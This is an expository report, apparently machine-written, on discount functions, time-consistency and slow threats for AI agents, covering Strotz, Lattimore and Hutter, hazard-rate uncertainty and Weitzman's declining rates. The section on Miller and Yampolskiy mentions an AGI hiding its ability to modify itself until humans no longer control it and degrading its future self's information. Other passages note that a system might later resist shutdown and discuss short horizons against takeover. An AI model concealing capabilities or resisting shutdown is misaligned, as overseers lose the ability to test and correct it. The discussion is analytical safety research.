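People show a similar reversal in laboratory experiments. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of subjects who preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but also preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

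### Which discount functions are time-consistent

An agent's discounting is time-consistent if the agent never wants to change its plan unless it learns something new. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions have this property. He imagined someone dividing a fixed stock of goods over a period of time, who could reconsider the division at any moment. His argument goes roughly as follows:

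1. The best division makes the last unit consumed equally valuable at every date, once the discount function has weighted it. How much the person allots to two future dates therefore depends on the ratio of their weights.
2. When a year has passed, both dates are a year closer. The old division is still the best one only if the ratio of the weights is the same as before.
3. This must be true for every pair of dates and however much time passes. Each extra year of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, which is geometric discounting.

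The result relies on Strotz's explicit assumption that the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is. He contrasted this with giving importance to a particular calendar date. Someone might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this reason does not get stronger as the day approaches.

Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a new set of discount weights at each age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when each new set is a multiple of the original one for all the dates still to come.

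If every weight triples, the total for every plan triples, and the ranking stays the same. The proof of the other direction uses a choice between one reward at an earlier date and a different reward at a later date, with sizes that make the agent exactly indifferent when it first makes its plan. If the ratio between the two dates' weights changes before the agent has to choose, it is no longer indifferent, and a tiny adjustment to the rewards would make it plan one thing and do the other. A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights for every pair of dates, so all its weights must change by the same factor.

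Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the weight depends only on the delay, then next year an event will have the weight that an event one year closer has today. The theorem requires this change to multiply every weight by the same factor, so each year of delay must have the same proportional effect. The theorem also shows that a fixed lifetime ending in 2050 is consistent, because the weights never change, while a constant fifty-year horizon is inconsistent, because each year it gives full weight to a date that previously had none.

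Slightly inconsistent discounting does little damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that what an agent loses by changing its plans later, measured by its original weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between each set of weights and the next. Rounding errors in a geometric discount function therefore can't cause serious trouble.

### A reward postponed for ever

Large inconsistencies can be disastrous. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. The agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it counts only rewards at the current step and the next one.

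At the first step, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. A geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 also waits at first, but it collects 3/4 at the third step, as it planned from the start.

Lattimore and Hutter note that serious reversals seem rare in chess programs and other programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead, presumably because most games don't offer rewards that keep improving in this way. Reversals may be a greater danger with slow threats, because there is often a reason to leave prevention until next year.

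An agent can also postpone forever without being inconsistent. Hutter (2006) writes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that "immortal agents are lazy". His example is an undiscounted agent that can collect a similar growing reward once. If the agent will live for a known number of steps, its best plan is to collect at the last one. As that number grows without limit, so does the delay, and in the limit the agent never collects.

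Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that constant-rate discounting can have this effect too. If a loss grows more slowly than the agent discounts it, the agent puts it off forever, which they compare to runaway debt. This agent follows its plan exactly, whereas the two-step agent fails at every step to do what it had just decided.

### A threat that the agent always means to prevent

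Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per year and can prevent a flood by paying 100 this year or 150 next year. Next year's payment has a weight of 1/2, so it counts as 75, and the agent prefers to wait. If the agent will face the same choice in year ten, it plans today to pay in year ten rather than wait, because 100 in year ten now counts as 9.1 and 150 in year eleven counts as 12.5. When year ten arrives, the comparison is again 100 against 75, and the agent waits.

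Suppose that preventing a flood costs 100 today and that the price rises by 50% every year. The flood will come in thirty years and cause a loss of 1,000,000. Today the agent counts that loss as 32,258, more than 300 times the current price of prevention. It intends to prevent the flood, and its best plan is to pay 150 next year.

Next year the price of prevention is 150, and paying 225 a year later counts as only 112.5, so the agent waits again. It repeats this reasoning every year. In year 16 the price is 65,684 and the agent counts the loss from the flood as 66,667, so it still intends to pay the following year. In year 17 the price is 98,526 but the loss counts as only 71,429, and prevention is never worth its price again. The agent therefore never prevents the flood, although it intended to for seventeen years and never considered the flood unimportant.

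A geometric agent that halved the weight every year would also let the flood happen, but it would never have planned to prevent it, because it would count the loss as about a thousandth of a unit today. If an agent reverses its plans, the weight its discount function gives the flood is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Naive, foresighted and self-binding agents

The agent above is naive because it assumes it will carry out its plans. Strotz described two alternatives. An agent that knows it will change its mind can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, or it can bind itself to the plan it prefers now. The three agents get very different results with the same flood and the same weights.

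| Agent | What happens | How it counts today |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never pays, loses 1,000,000 in year 30 | 32,258 |
| Foresighted | Pays 100 this year | 100 |
| Self-binding | Commits itself to pay 150 next year | 75 |

The foresighted agent treats its later selves as other players in a game and works backwards. In year 16 it will pay if it has not already paid, because the price is slightly below the discounted loss and it will not pay in any later year. In years 13, 14 and 15 it would rather wait until year 16. In year 12 it would pay, because the price is 12,975 and the year 16 payment, discounted to year 12, is 13,137. The pattern repeats every four years, back to the present. If the agent does not pay 100 now, it will not pay until year four, when the price is 506. Discounted to today, that is just over 101, so the agent pays now.

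This is a good outcome for the city, but it depends on details in the distant future. If the flood would cause a loss of 1,500,000 instead, the last year in which the agent would pay becomes year 17, and the whole pattern moves by one year. The agent then waits until next year and pays 150. A larger disaster therefore makes it act later. (These calculations are original to this report, but the method is the standard one for such games.)

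The game may also have more than one solution. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two for the agent with the two-step horizon. In one, it would collect the reward at any odd-numbered step, so it takes 1/2 immediately, and in the other, it would collect at any even-numbered step, so it waits once and takes 2/3. Both solutions are stable because no single self can do better by departing from them. The first self would prefer the second solution and could choose it by waiting, but in general it is unclear how the selves would settle on the same one. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to give agents consistent discount functions.

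Foresight can also take a great deal of computation. Gan and colleagues study an agent that, at any given time, applies the same discount factor to every future step, but whose factor changes as it gets older. In their example, the agent can have 100 at step three or 110 at step four. With a discount factor of 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110. One step later, its discount factor has dropped to 0.75 and it prefers the 100. The same would happen to an AI system whose developers adjusted its discount factor between versions, even if every version discounted geometrically.

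They show that a stable solution always exists, but that finding one is EXPTIME-hard. No method can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, although polynomial-time methods exist when the discount factor is constant. The result applies to the worst cases, and simpler ones can be easy to solve. The flood example took only a few lines of arithmetic.

Strotz argued that a foresighted agent that can't bind itself ends up acting as if it discounted geometrically, at whatever rate its true discount function is falling at the present moment. With k = 1, this would be a half-life of about eight months, and the long tail would have no influence. His rule does not hold in general. Economists have since shown that when an agent with logarithmic utility divides a fixed stock over a hundred years, a foresighted agent saves exactly as much as a naive one. With k = 1, it uses 19% of the stock in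 the first year, whereas Strotz's rule implies about 63%. The weights on distant years therefore still affect what a foresighted agent does.

An agent that can bind itself does better by its present standards than one that can only foresee its reversals. In the flood example, it would give up as much as 25 today to reliably commit itself to paying next year. Strotz took the motto for his article from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, and his modern examples include savings plans, insurance policies and joining the army. He thought uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from binding themselves more often. An AI system that committed itself to a particular flood defence could likewise find out later that another one was better.

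Debt can also act as a commitment. If the agent can borrow 100 at 10% interest, it can prevent the flood now and owe 110 next year, which it discounts to 55 today. Borrowing is better than any of the three options in the table, as long as the lender can make the agent repay.

The overseers of an AI system could also bind it. Strotz suggested that a person can judge fairly between two dates as long as neither is close. By this reasoning, overseers who wanted to learn how a hyperbolic system weighs slow threats should have it choose now what to do in ten years, and then hold it to that choice.

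### Weights fixed by calendar date

An agent can use hyperbolic weights and still be consistent if it assigns them to calendar dates once and keeps them. Suppose that in 2026 it gives 2036 a weight of 1/11 and 2037 a weight of 1/12. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, it will never reverse its plans, because these weights never change. In 2036, when it must choose between paying 100 at once and paying 150 a year later, it still compares 9.1 with 12.5, so it pays the 100.

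Miller and Yampolskiy propose this as the way an AI system might repair itself. It would replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where t is still the delay and m is the time since it made the change. An agent with m years behind it then gives an event n years ahead, compared with the present, a weight of

(1 + m)/(1 + m + n) = 1/(1 + n/(1 + m)).

This is a hyperbolic discount function with k equal to 1/(1 + m), so k falls as the agent gets older. For a new agent, the first year of delay halves an outcome's weight. After 99 years, k is 0.01, and a year of delay reduces the weight by about 1%. A threat a century away has a weight of 0.0099 for the new agent and 0.5 for the 99-year-old agent.

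Power discounting makes an agent more farsighted with age in the same way. Hutter sees some appeal in this because the designer doesn't have to choose a single time scale in advance. He also remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived.

However, the designer has to choose when the clock starts. If a system began each session at time zero, it would be as impatient in its thousandth session as in its first, and its plans would reverse between sessions like those of any other hyperbolic agent. A copy that started later would also disagree with the original about when to act. These problems go away if the weights refer to a date in the outside world and every copy knows the date.

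Designers do not always want a system to become more patient. A system that is too impatient to resist shutdown when it is new may later become patient enough to resist, and tests in its first year would not reveal how it will weigh its survival after thirty years of operation.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, built a learning agent with weights of this kind. They counted time from the start of each task and let the agent's policy depend on how much time had passed. With k = 1, the fraction of the weight that remains after one more step rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 at the ninth step. Their agent outperformed an earlier hyperbolic agent that used a single policy throughout, in a simple environment and on Atari video games. So some of a hyperbolic agent's poor results may come from forcing it to act as though its weights did not depend on time.

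Their work also shows that hyperbolic weights don't always make an agent more patient. In one small problem, the agent chooses among six targets, with more distant targets taking longer to reach. An agent that cared only about expected reward chose the nearest target with hyperbolic weights and the second nearest with a geometric discount factor of 0.8. Hyperbolic weights had the opposite effect on two risk-averse agents, which chose the fifth and sixth targets instead of the third and fourth. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later, so which agent looks further ahead depends on where the good options are.

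The long tail makes the mathematics of learning harder because the factor that shrinks errors at each update approaches 1 over time. For tasks with no end, Moghimi and colleagues approximate the best policy by following the chosen discount function up to a planning horizon and then switching to geometric discounting. The designer's choice of horizon therefore determines how much of the long tail the agent keeps.

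### The warning about AGI

Miller and Yampolskiy wrote their article to warn people who theorise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what humans can do. These theorists often borrow the economists' model of a rational agent, which includes a constant discount rate. They may then assume without noticing that an AGI would trust its future self to carry out its plans.

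Miller and Yampolskiy expect this assumption to be wrong in many cases. An AGI that took its values from people might also inherit their inconsistency. If an AGI's utility function instead emerged unpredictably from its code, they think it would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. Most functions of delay are inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that any weights are consistent if the agent fixes them by date. Whether "most" ways of discounting lead to reversals therefore depends on whether one counts functions of delay or weights fixed by date. Thorstad objected to similar arguments about power-seeking because training does not select goals at random, and it does not select discount functions at random either. The warning does not depend on the counting argument, because a capable agent need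 not discount at a constant rate. One would have to test a particular system to learn whether its plans reverse.

One might expect an inconsistent AGI to repair itself, since its present self always has a reason to stop its later selves from changing the plan. Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why it might not:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- It may dislike changing its utility function, or be unable to do so without giving up other goals.
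- It may have an easier way to bind its future self.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it.
- The repair takes time, and if the AGI is racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds may cost more than they are worth.
- It may have no reliable clock, because time passes at different rates near a black hole or at high speed.

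Some of these possibilities are more worrying than the inconsistency. An agent that wanted to bind its future self might make that self less intelligent, take away some of its resources or feed it poor information, so that it had to rely on the earlier plan. Overseers who later found a poorly informed system following old instructions would not easily guess why. The concealment is also a problem, because an AGI that looked inconsistent in tests might be waiting to fix itself.

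The nanosecond argument is the least convincing. An agent that cares enough about the distant future to race for galaxies would lose far more by postponing its plans year after year than by pausing briefly to fix them.

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to pick one with consistent preferences. The advice seems sound, but it doesn't determine how patient the AGI should be. A geometric function with a half-life of one year and hyperbolic weights fixed by date both produce consistent preferences, but they give very different weights to a flood in 2126.

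### Whether reversals are irrational

Goetz's claim that every alternative to geometric discounting is inconsistent is false for weights fixed by date but true for functions that depend only on delay. People usually conclude that an agent with such a function is irrational, for example because a trader could exploit it. Suppose the agent in the Monday example starts with a right to the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it would pay up to 2 to exchange this for the 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it would pay up to 1 to change back, leaving it with its original right and less money.

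Miller and Yampolskiy reply that economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it acts on them. The inconsistent agent meets this standard at any one moment. It disagrees only with its earlier and later selves, which is no more irrational than two people disagreeing.

Strotz took a position between these. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences at different times conflict, and he thought it irrational to stick to yesterday's plan just because it was best yesterday. But he added that a rational person must take the conflict into account. By this standard only the naive agent is at fault, because it predicts its own behaviour badly. The trader's scheme supports this view. A foresighted agent would refuse to pay for the first exchange, knowing that it would want the 16 again on Tuesday.

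Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a forward-looking agent should care not only about the momentary utility it will receive in each future period, but also about its overall well-being in that period, which includes how it will then feel about its own future. They conclude that such an agent must be time-inconsistent.

For example, suppose an agent's well-being today is today's utility, plus 0.4 times its well-being next year, plus 0.2 times its well-being the year after. Next year's utility then has a weight of 0.4. Utility in two years counts once directly, with a weight of 0.2, and once through next year's well-being, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so its total weight is 0.36. The first year of delay reduces the weight by 60% and the second by only 10%. The weights would be geometric only if the agent cared directly about next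 year's well-being and about later years' well-being only through it.

The argument is stronger for people, who can enjoy or dread what is coming, than for an artificial agent, whose designer can specify how much each year's utility counts. An agent could also avoid the double counting by caring about what happens in each year and ignoring how it will feel then about later years. Some inconsistency may be easier to justify, since an agent that is unsure how dangerous its world is can arrive at hyperbolic weights without any pure time preference.

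## Discounting that comes from uncertainty and opportunity cost

Many people who defend discounting would discount a death in 2126 because it may never happen, or because money invested now could buy much more protection later, not because they think it is less bad than a death today. An agent that discounted only for these reasons would have no pure time preference, and its discount function would summarise the risks and returns it expected. This changes the conclusion about slow threats mainly when the agent can reduce the risk that makes it discount.

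### From a hazard rate to a discount function

Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it survives to collect it, and it faces a known, constant hazard rate λ. In a short interval of length Δ, it survives with probability about 1 − λΔ. To last t years it has to survive t/Δ such intervals in a row, and the probability of that approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The agent should multiply the reward by this probability, which is geometric discounting at the rate λ. The discount factor γ is then e^(−λ), the probability of surviving one more step, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) points out.

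An engineer who interprets γ this way is assuming that the agent knows exactly how dangerous its world is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that knows the hazard rate is constant but not what it is. The agent should average the survival probabilities over all the rates it considers possible. Suppose its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the probability density of a rate λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The weight of a reward after t years is then:

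1. ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ, integrated from zero to infinity.
2. Combining the exponents gives (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ.
3. The integral of e^(−λa) from zero to infinity is 1/a. With a = t + 1/k, the weight is (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k).
4. Multiplying out gives 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, and k turns out to be the average hazard rate.

The long tail comes from the possibility that the world is much safer than average. If an agent knows that the hazard rate is 0.1 a year, its chance of surviving a century is about 1 in 22,000. If its beliefs about the rate instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the chance is 1 in 11. The uncertain agent assigns about 10% probability to a hazard rate below 0.01, and these safe worlds account for two thirds of its chance of surviving the century.

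Other beliefs about the hazard rate lead to other discount functions. For beliefs that follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives a weight of 1/(1 + t/b)^a, where a and b are the distribution's shape and rate. This is the hyperbola with its denominator raised to the power a. If a is 1 or less, the total weight is infinite because the agent gives so much probability to hazard rates near zero that its expected lifetime is infinite.

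The agent must also believe that the unknown hazard rate is constant. If a new rate were drawn every year from the exponential distribution with mean 0.1, each year would multiply the weight by 1/1.1. Discounting would then be geometric, and an event a century away would have a weight of 0.00007 instead of 0.09.

### Why an updating agent keeps its plans

An agent with hyperbolic weights can reverse its plans merely because time passes, but Sozou's agent need not. It discounts because it might not survive, and each year it survives is evidence that its world is fairly safe. After t years its expected hazard rate is k/(1 + kt), so if k is 0.1 a year, the expected rate is 0.1 at first, 0.05 after ten years and 0.01 after ninety.

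The earlier agent with k = 1 planned to prevent a flood by paying 100 in year ten, but when year ten arrived, it preferred to pay 150 in year eleven. If its discount weights come from uncertainty about the hazard rate, it pays the 100 as planned. Surviving for ten years lowers its expected hazard rate from 1 to 1/11. Its chance of surviving one more year is then 11/12, so a payment of 150 next year counts as 137.5, which is more than 100.

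The agent's original plan had already assumed this. A payment in year ten matters only if the agent is still there to make it, so the agent compared the two payments using the hazard rate it would expect after surviving ten years. The result is the same as fixing hyperbolic weights by calendar date, which Miller and Yampolskiy proposed as a repair for an inconsistent AI system. A system that learned from its own survival would not need that repair.

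Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use this result to argue that Sozou's theory can't explain why people change their minds. In an example they take from other economists, someone has to choose in February between seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Most people would choose the earlier date and then want to postpone the work as 1 April approached. If their discounting came from an uncertain hazard, they should become more determined not to postpone it.

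Economists use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean either that people are more patient when they choose between two distant rewards than between two near ones, or that people reverse a choice as the rewards get closer. Sozou's theory explains the first pattern but not the second.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. For example, a blackbird that can watch only one bush might choose between 100 calories of raspberries, due to ripen in ten days, and 125 calories of blackberries, due in fifteen. Each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before it is due, and crows may eat it first, with a hazard rate of 0.1 a day. At the start, the raspberries have an expected value of about 50 calories and the blackberries about 56, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If nothing has ripened or disappeared by day ten, the raspberries are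 worth 100 and the blackberries only 87, because most of the chance of an early crop has passed, so the bird should switch. An AI system that changes its plan may likewise have learned something from the fact that nothing has happened.

Bad news can change the plan too. If the agent facing the flood discovered in year ten that its hazard rate really was 1 a year, it would count next year's payment of 150 as 55 and wait. Changing the plan this way is not time-inconsistent, because the agent has learned something new.

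### The lowest plausible rate

Economists reached a similar result for interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) observed that constant discounting makes a cataclysm in four hundred years much less important than one in three hundred, although almost nobody feels this way. At 5% a year the difference is a factor of more than 130. He argued that uncertainty about interest rates centuries from now lowers the rate we should use.

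The mistake is to average the possible rates, when one should average the weights they produce. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year forever. The average rate is 5.5%, but the average weight falls much more slowly than it would at 5.5%:

| Delay | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate | Weight at a constant 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.64 | 4.5% | 0.58 |
| 100 years | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.0041 |
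| 1,000 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

For an event 100 years away, the average weight is about 45 times the weight at a constant 5.5%. The 10% scenario contributes almost nothing at that distance, because discounting at 10% reduces the event to less than a twenty-thousandth of its value. The average is therefore about half the weight at 1%, and beyond 100 years it falls by about 1% a year.

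Weitzman proved this for any number of scenarios. The discount rate at time t is an average of the possible rates, each counted in proportion to its probability times the weight it gives to time t. As t grows, the lowest rate's share of this average approaches 100%, however unlikely that rate was at the start. Even if the 1% rate had only a 1 in 100 chance of being correct, its share would exceed half after about 51 years.

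The lowest rate may be zero. An agent that gives a 1% chance to a rate of zero forever must give every future event at least 1% of its full weight, even one a billion years away. If the agent discounts because of hazards, a rate of zero forever means that its world becomes permanently safe. But if the lowest plausible rate is above zero, the weight still shrinks towards zero. In the table, an event a thousand years away counts for about 1/44,000 of its full value.

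Some assumptions behind Weitzman's result fit catastrophes poorly. The investment must be small compared with the world economy, and its benefits must be the same in every scenario. Preventing the collapse of civilisation isn't a small investment, and a sea wall may be worth more in a future where growth has failed and people cannot afford to move. The uncertainty about interest rates must also last. If interest rates always return to the same average, the discount rate eventually stops falling. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) reports that two centuries of American data were not enough to determine whether interest rates do this.

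The economist Christian Gollier raised a different problem in 2004. If you invest 1 for a century at a rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, you end up with about 11,000 on average. A project that costs 1 today would have to return 11,000 to match this, which implies a discount rate of 9.3%. Averaging future values instead of present ones moves the rate towards the highest possible one. Most economists who joined the debate accepted something like Weitzman's conclusion, but they still disagree about why it holds and under what conditions. Britain and France have nevertheless adopted declining discount rates for public projects.

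This puzzle does not arise when the discount comes from a hazard. The chance of surviving for a century is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate, so Weitzman's method is correct. The case for a declining discount rate is therefore stronger for an agent that is unsure how long its world will last than for one that is unsure about interest rates.

### When the threat is a cause of the discount

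Fedus and colleagues show that, in their model, uncertain hazards and discounting can be exchanged for each other without changing the value of any policy. They draw a hazard rate at the start of each episode, and the agent's actions don't affect it. The equivalence doesn't hold for an agent that wants to prevent a slow threat, because that agent is trying to change the hazard rate.

Suppose a city produces one unit of value a year for as long as it exists. An old dam above the city has a hazard rate of 0.9% a year, and its failure would destroy the city for good. All other dangers add 0.1%. An agent with no pure time preference discounts the city's future at 1% a year and values it at 1/0.01, or 100 years of full value. If the agent repairs the dam, the total hazard rate drops to 0.1% and the city's future is worth 1,000 years of full value, so the repair is worth 900.

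An agent that also has a pure time preference adds it to the hazard rate. If that preference is 1% a year, the future is worth 50 years before the repair and 91 after it, so the repair is worth only 41 years. The next table adds a slower threat, in which the dam is sound today but becomes dangerous in a hundred years, with the same hazard rate from then on.

| Pure time preference | Worth of removing the danger today | Worth of removing the danger that starts in 100 years |
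|---|---|---|
| None | 900 years | 814 years |
| 1% a year | 41 years | 14 years |
| Half-life of 10 years | 1.6 years | about half a day |

The patient agent discounts the slow threat by only about 10% relative to the immediate one, because there is about a 10% chance that something else destroys the city in the meantime. The agent with a ten-year half-life would give up only half a day of the city's value to remove the same threat.

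Repairing the dam today also raises the weight the agent gives to later events. For the patient agent, the weight of a benefit to the city in 200 years rises from 0.14 to 0.82, so projects that were not worth starting before the repair may be worth starting afterwards. For an agent with a pure time preference of 1%, the weight also rises sixfold, but only from 0.02 to 0.11, because its pure time preference still applies.

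A designer could lose this benefit by accident. An engineer might estimate that the city has a 1% chance of destruction each year and write a 1% discount rate into an AI system's utility function to account for it. If the engineer then leaves the danger out of the system's model of the world to avoid counting it twice, the system will assign no value to repairing the dam. If the danger stays in the model, the system will value the repair at 41 years instead of 900. The discount rate came from a real hazard, but it behaves like pure time preference because the rate is fixed whatever the system does.

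The hazard therefore belongs in the model of the world, where the system can represent its causes. A patient agent still gives less weight, as it should, to a threat that may never arrive, or that may arrive after the city it would harm is gone.

### The agent's death and the loss of what it values

A hazard can destroy an agent without destroying what the agent cares about. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model these two risks separately for people. Each year, each person dies with probability m, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. A selfish person discounts for both risks, with a yearly discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). If the population stays the same size, someone who cares equally about later generations discounts only for extinction, with a factor of 1 − M, because newborns replace the people who die.

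They also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which births only partly make up for deaths because a child carries about half of a parent's genes. The table below applies their formulas to an annual death rate of 2% and assumes that this halves the effect of births.

| What the agent values | Half-life if M is 0.1% | Half-life if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Its own consumption | 33 years | 23 years |
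| Its genetic lineage | 62 years | 34 years |
| A population of constant size | 693 years | 69 years |

Extinction risk adds about the same amount to every discount rate, but the proportional increase is largest for the agent that cares about the whole population. Individual deaths give that agent no reason to discount the future as long as other people survive.

An AI system that values only its own reward is like the selfish person, and its chance of being shut down adds directly to its discount rate. A system that values the city is closer to the person who cares about later generations. Shutdown may stop it from helping the city in 2126, but it doesn't make the city's welfare matter less. The system should therefore consider its chance of being shut down when it chooses how to help, for example by building a dam that will stand without it, but not when it decides how much a flood matters.

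Mortality also explains little of the impatience people show in experiments. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, far above the death rate of almost any group of adults. Subjects may doubt that the experimenter will pay, but the average is also far above the roughly 5% that economists usually assume for whole economies. An AI system trained to copy these choices would learn much more impatience than the risk of death could justify.

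### Whether greater danger weakens the case for prevention

Growiec and Prettner argue that extinction risk makes people impatient, and that impatient people invest less in preventing extinction. Paradoxically, a higher risk therefore weakens the incentive to reduce it. They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk itself. This exception covers most of what people would call preventing extinction, so the strength of the paradox depends on how a measure affects the risk.

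A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows the difference. An agent with no pure time preference gives equal value to every year a civilisation survives. If the hazard rate is constant, the civilisation's expected remaining lifetime in years is one divided by the annual rate. The table shows how much several measures would add to that lifetime at different hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | Weight of a benefit in 100 years | No hazard for the next ten years | Permanent cut of 0.1 percentage points | Permanent cut to 0.1% |
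|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 0.82 | 10 years | 500 years | 500 years |
| 1% a year | 0.37 | 10 years | 11 years | 900 years |
| 5% a year | 0.0067 | 10 years | 0.4 years | 980 years |

The paradox clearly holds for investments that don't affect the hazard. A forest that will be valuable in a century is hardly worth planting if civilisation has a 5% chance each year of ending. The paradox also holds for a measure that removes one small danger among many, since the other dangers will probably end civilisation before the improvement matters much.

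The paradox doesn't hold for a measure that makes the world safe for a limited time. Ten years without any hazard add exactly ten years to the expected future, however dangerous the world is otherwise. In a more dangerous world, the measure is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. The paradox reverses for a measure that permanently removes nearly all of the danger, because such a measure is worth most when the danger is greatest.

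Whether a patient agent should put much effort into a slow threat therefore depends on what it believes about other threats. If new technologies will always create new dangers, the hazard rate may never fall far, and preventing one catastrophe a century from now would add only a little time before another occurs. If civilisation can reach a state in which it is safe from almost all threats, preventing that catastrophe may save a very long future.

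The agent doesn't have to be sure which of these is true. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to a long-run hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a 10% chance to 1 in 10 million. The expected length of the future is about a million years, almost all of it from the less likely case. This is Weitzman's argument again, and it makes a patient agent's conclusions depend heavily on a small probability that is hard to estimate.

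### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the price of waiting

People thinking about AI took up the dispute over pure time preference in January 2008. In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted discounting for inflation, for the return on other investments and for catastrophes that may destroy the resources or the people who would use them, but he objected to a discount rate in an agent's basic preferences. He thought that caring 5% more about a poor family that needs clean water in 2008 than about a similar family that needs it in 2009 was "pure discrimination", no better than discriminating by race.

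In one of his examples, an agent that discounts welfare at a 5% rate would spare one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. He also mentioned would-be AI designers who planned to end their system's horizon after a thousand years because they couldn't make the math work for an infinite one. He wrote that such a system would be willing to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

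A thousand-year horizon might not be quite that dangerous. If the system cared about the wishes of people alive in year 1,000, and they didn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode, it would have a reason to prevent the explosion. But this would protect later generations only as far as earlier ones worried about them, and it would fail if nobody in year 1,000 knew what was coming.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in the post "For Discount Rates" that we can discount the future without valuing future people less. If we want to help them, we can invest money and leave them the proceeds. At 5% a year, 1 unit invested today becomes about 131 in a century. If the same unit could instead prevent a loss of 100 then, future people would be better off with the investment, at the same cost to us. They should therefore want us to apply the discount rate too.

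Hanson accepted that people living at different times would prefer to divide resources differently, and suggested that they make deals. For example, people alive today could invest for future generations, who would agree to honour their memory in return.

The two arguments are more compatible than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky was writing about how much a person's welfare matters, and Hanson was mainly asking how to get the most for a given sacrifice. An agent can give present and future people equal weight and still reject a flood defence because investing the money would do more good. It goes wrong only if it copies the 5% into its utility function and treats future suffering as less bad.

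Some would defend discounting utility at the market rate, because people who borrow and lend at 5% reveal that they prefer money sooner. But interest rates partly reflect economic growth, since people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them. An AI system whose utility function already accounts for this would count it twice if it also discounted utility at the market rate. And if a slow threat would leave people poorer than they are today, an extra dollar would be worth more to them later, not less. Kelleher (2024) examines four reasons economists have given for tying discount rates to market interest rates, and concludes that philosophers have correctly criticised three but misunderstood the fourth because they overlooked the framework it belongs to.

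Hanson's argument is strongest when money can make up for the loss. Future people could use the 131 units to rebuild a flooded city or move elsewhere, but money can't compensate anyone for extinction. The argument also depends on someone making the investment and protecting it for a century. If the agent rejects the flood defence because it could invest the money instead, but then spends the money on something else, future people get neither the defence nor the 131 units.

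### When investment returns end

Discounting based on investment returns can last only as long as the returns do. Weitzman ties the interest rate in the far future to the long-run productivity of capital, which depends on growth, technology and the state of the environment. None of these has to support a positive return forever. One dollar growing at 5% a year would become 10⁸⁰ dollars in less than 3,800 years, roughly one dollar for every atom in the observable universe.

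Suppose an agent expects to earn 5% a year on its investments for the next 200 years and nothing after that. An event 200 years away has a weight of about 1/17,000, because the agent would have to invest about 1/17,000 of a unit today to have one unit by then. An event a million years away has the same weight. With a pure time preference of 5% a year, the weight would keep falling and would be below 10⁻²¹ after a thousand years.

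A weight of 1/17,000 is still low enough to rule out many projects. But this agent may still be focused on the distant future, and saving for it because it expects to be able to do more good later. An observer might find it hard to distinguish an AI system accumulating money to prevent a disaster in 2226 from one that only wanted the money.

Saving money to deal with a threat later works only if the money grows faster than the cost of stopping the threat. Even then, no amount of money will help if the work starts too late to finish in time.

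## Short time horizons as a safety measure

An AI system that gives the distant future almost no weight won't protect people from a slow disaster, but it also has little reason to plan one. Some people have therefore suggested making AI systems impatient on purpose. Taking over the world would probably require months or years of preparation, and a system with a short enough discounting half-life would give the result too little weight to justify the wait. It would also sacrifice less to avoid shutdown.

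### A hundred half-lives

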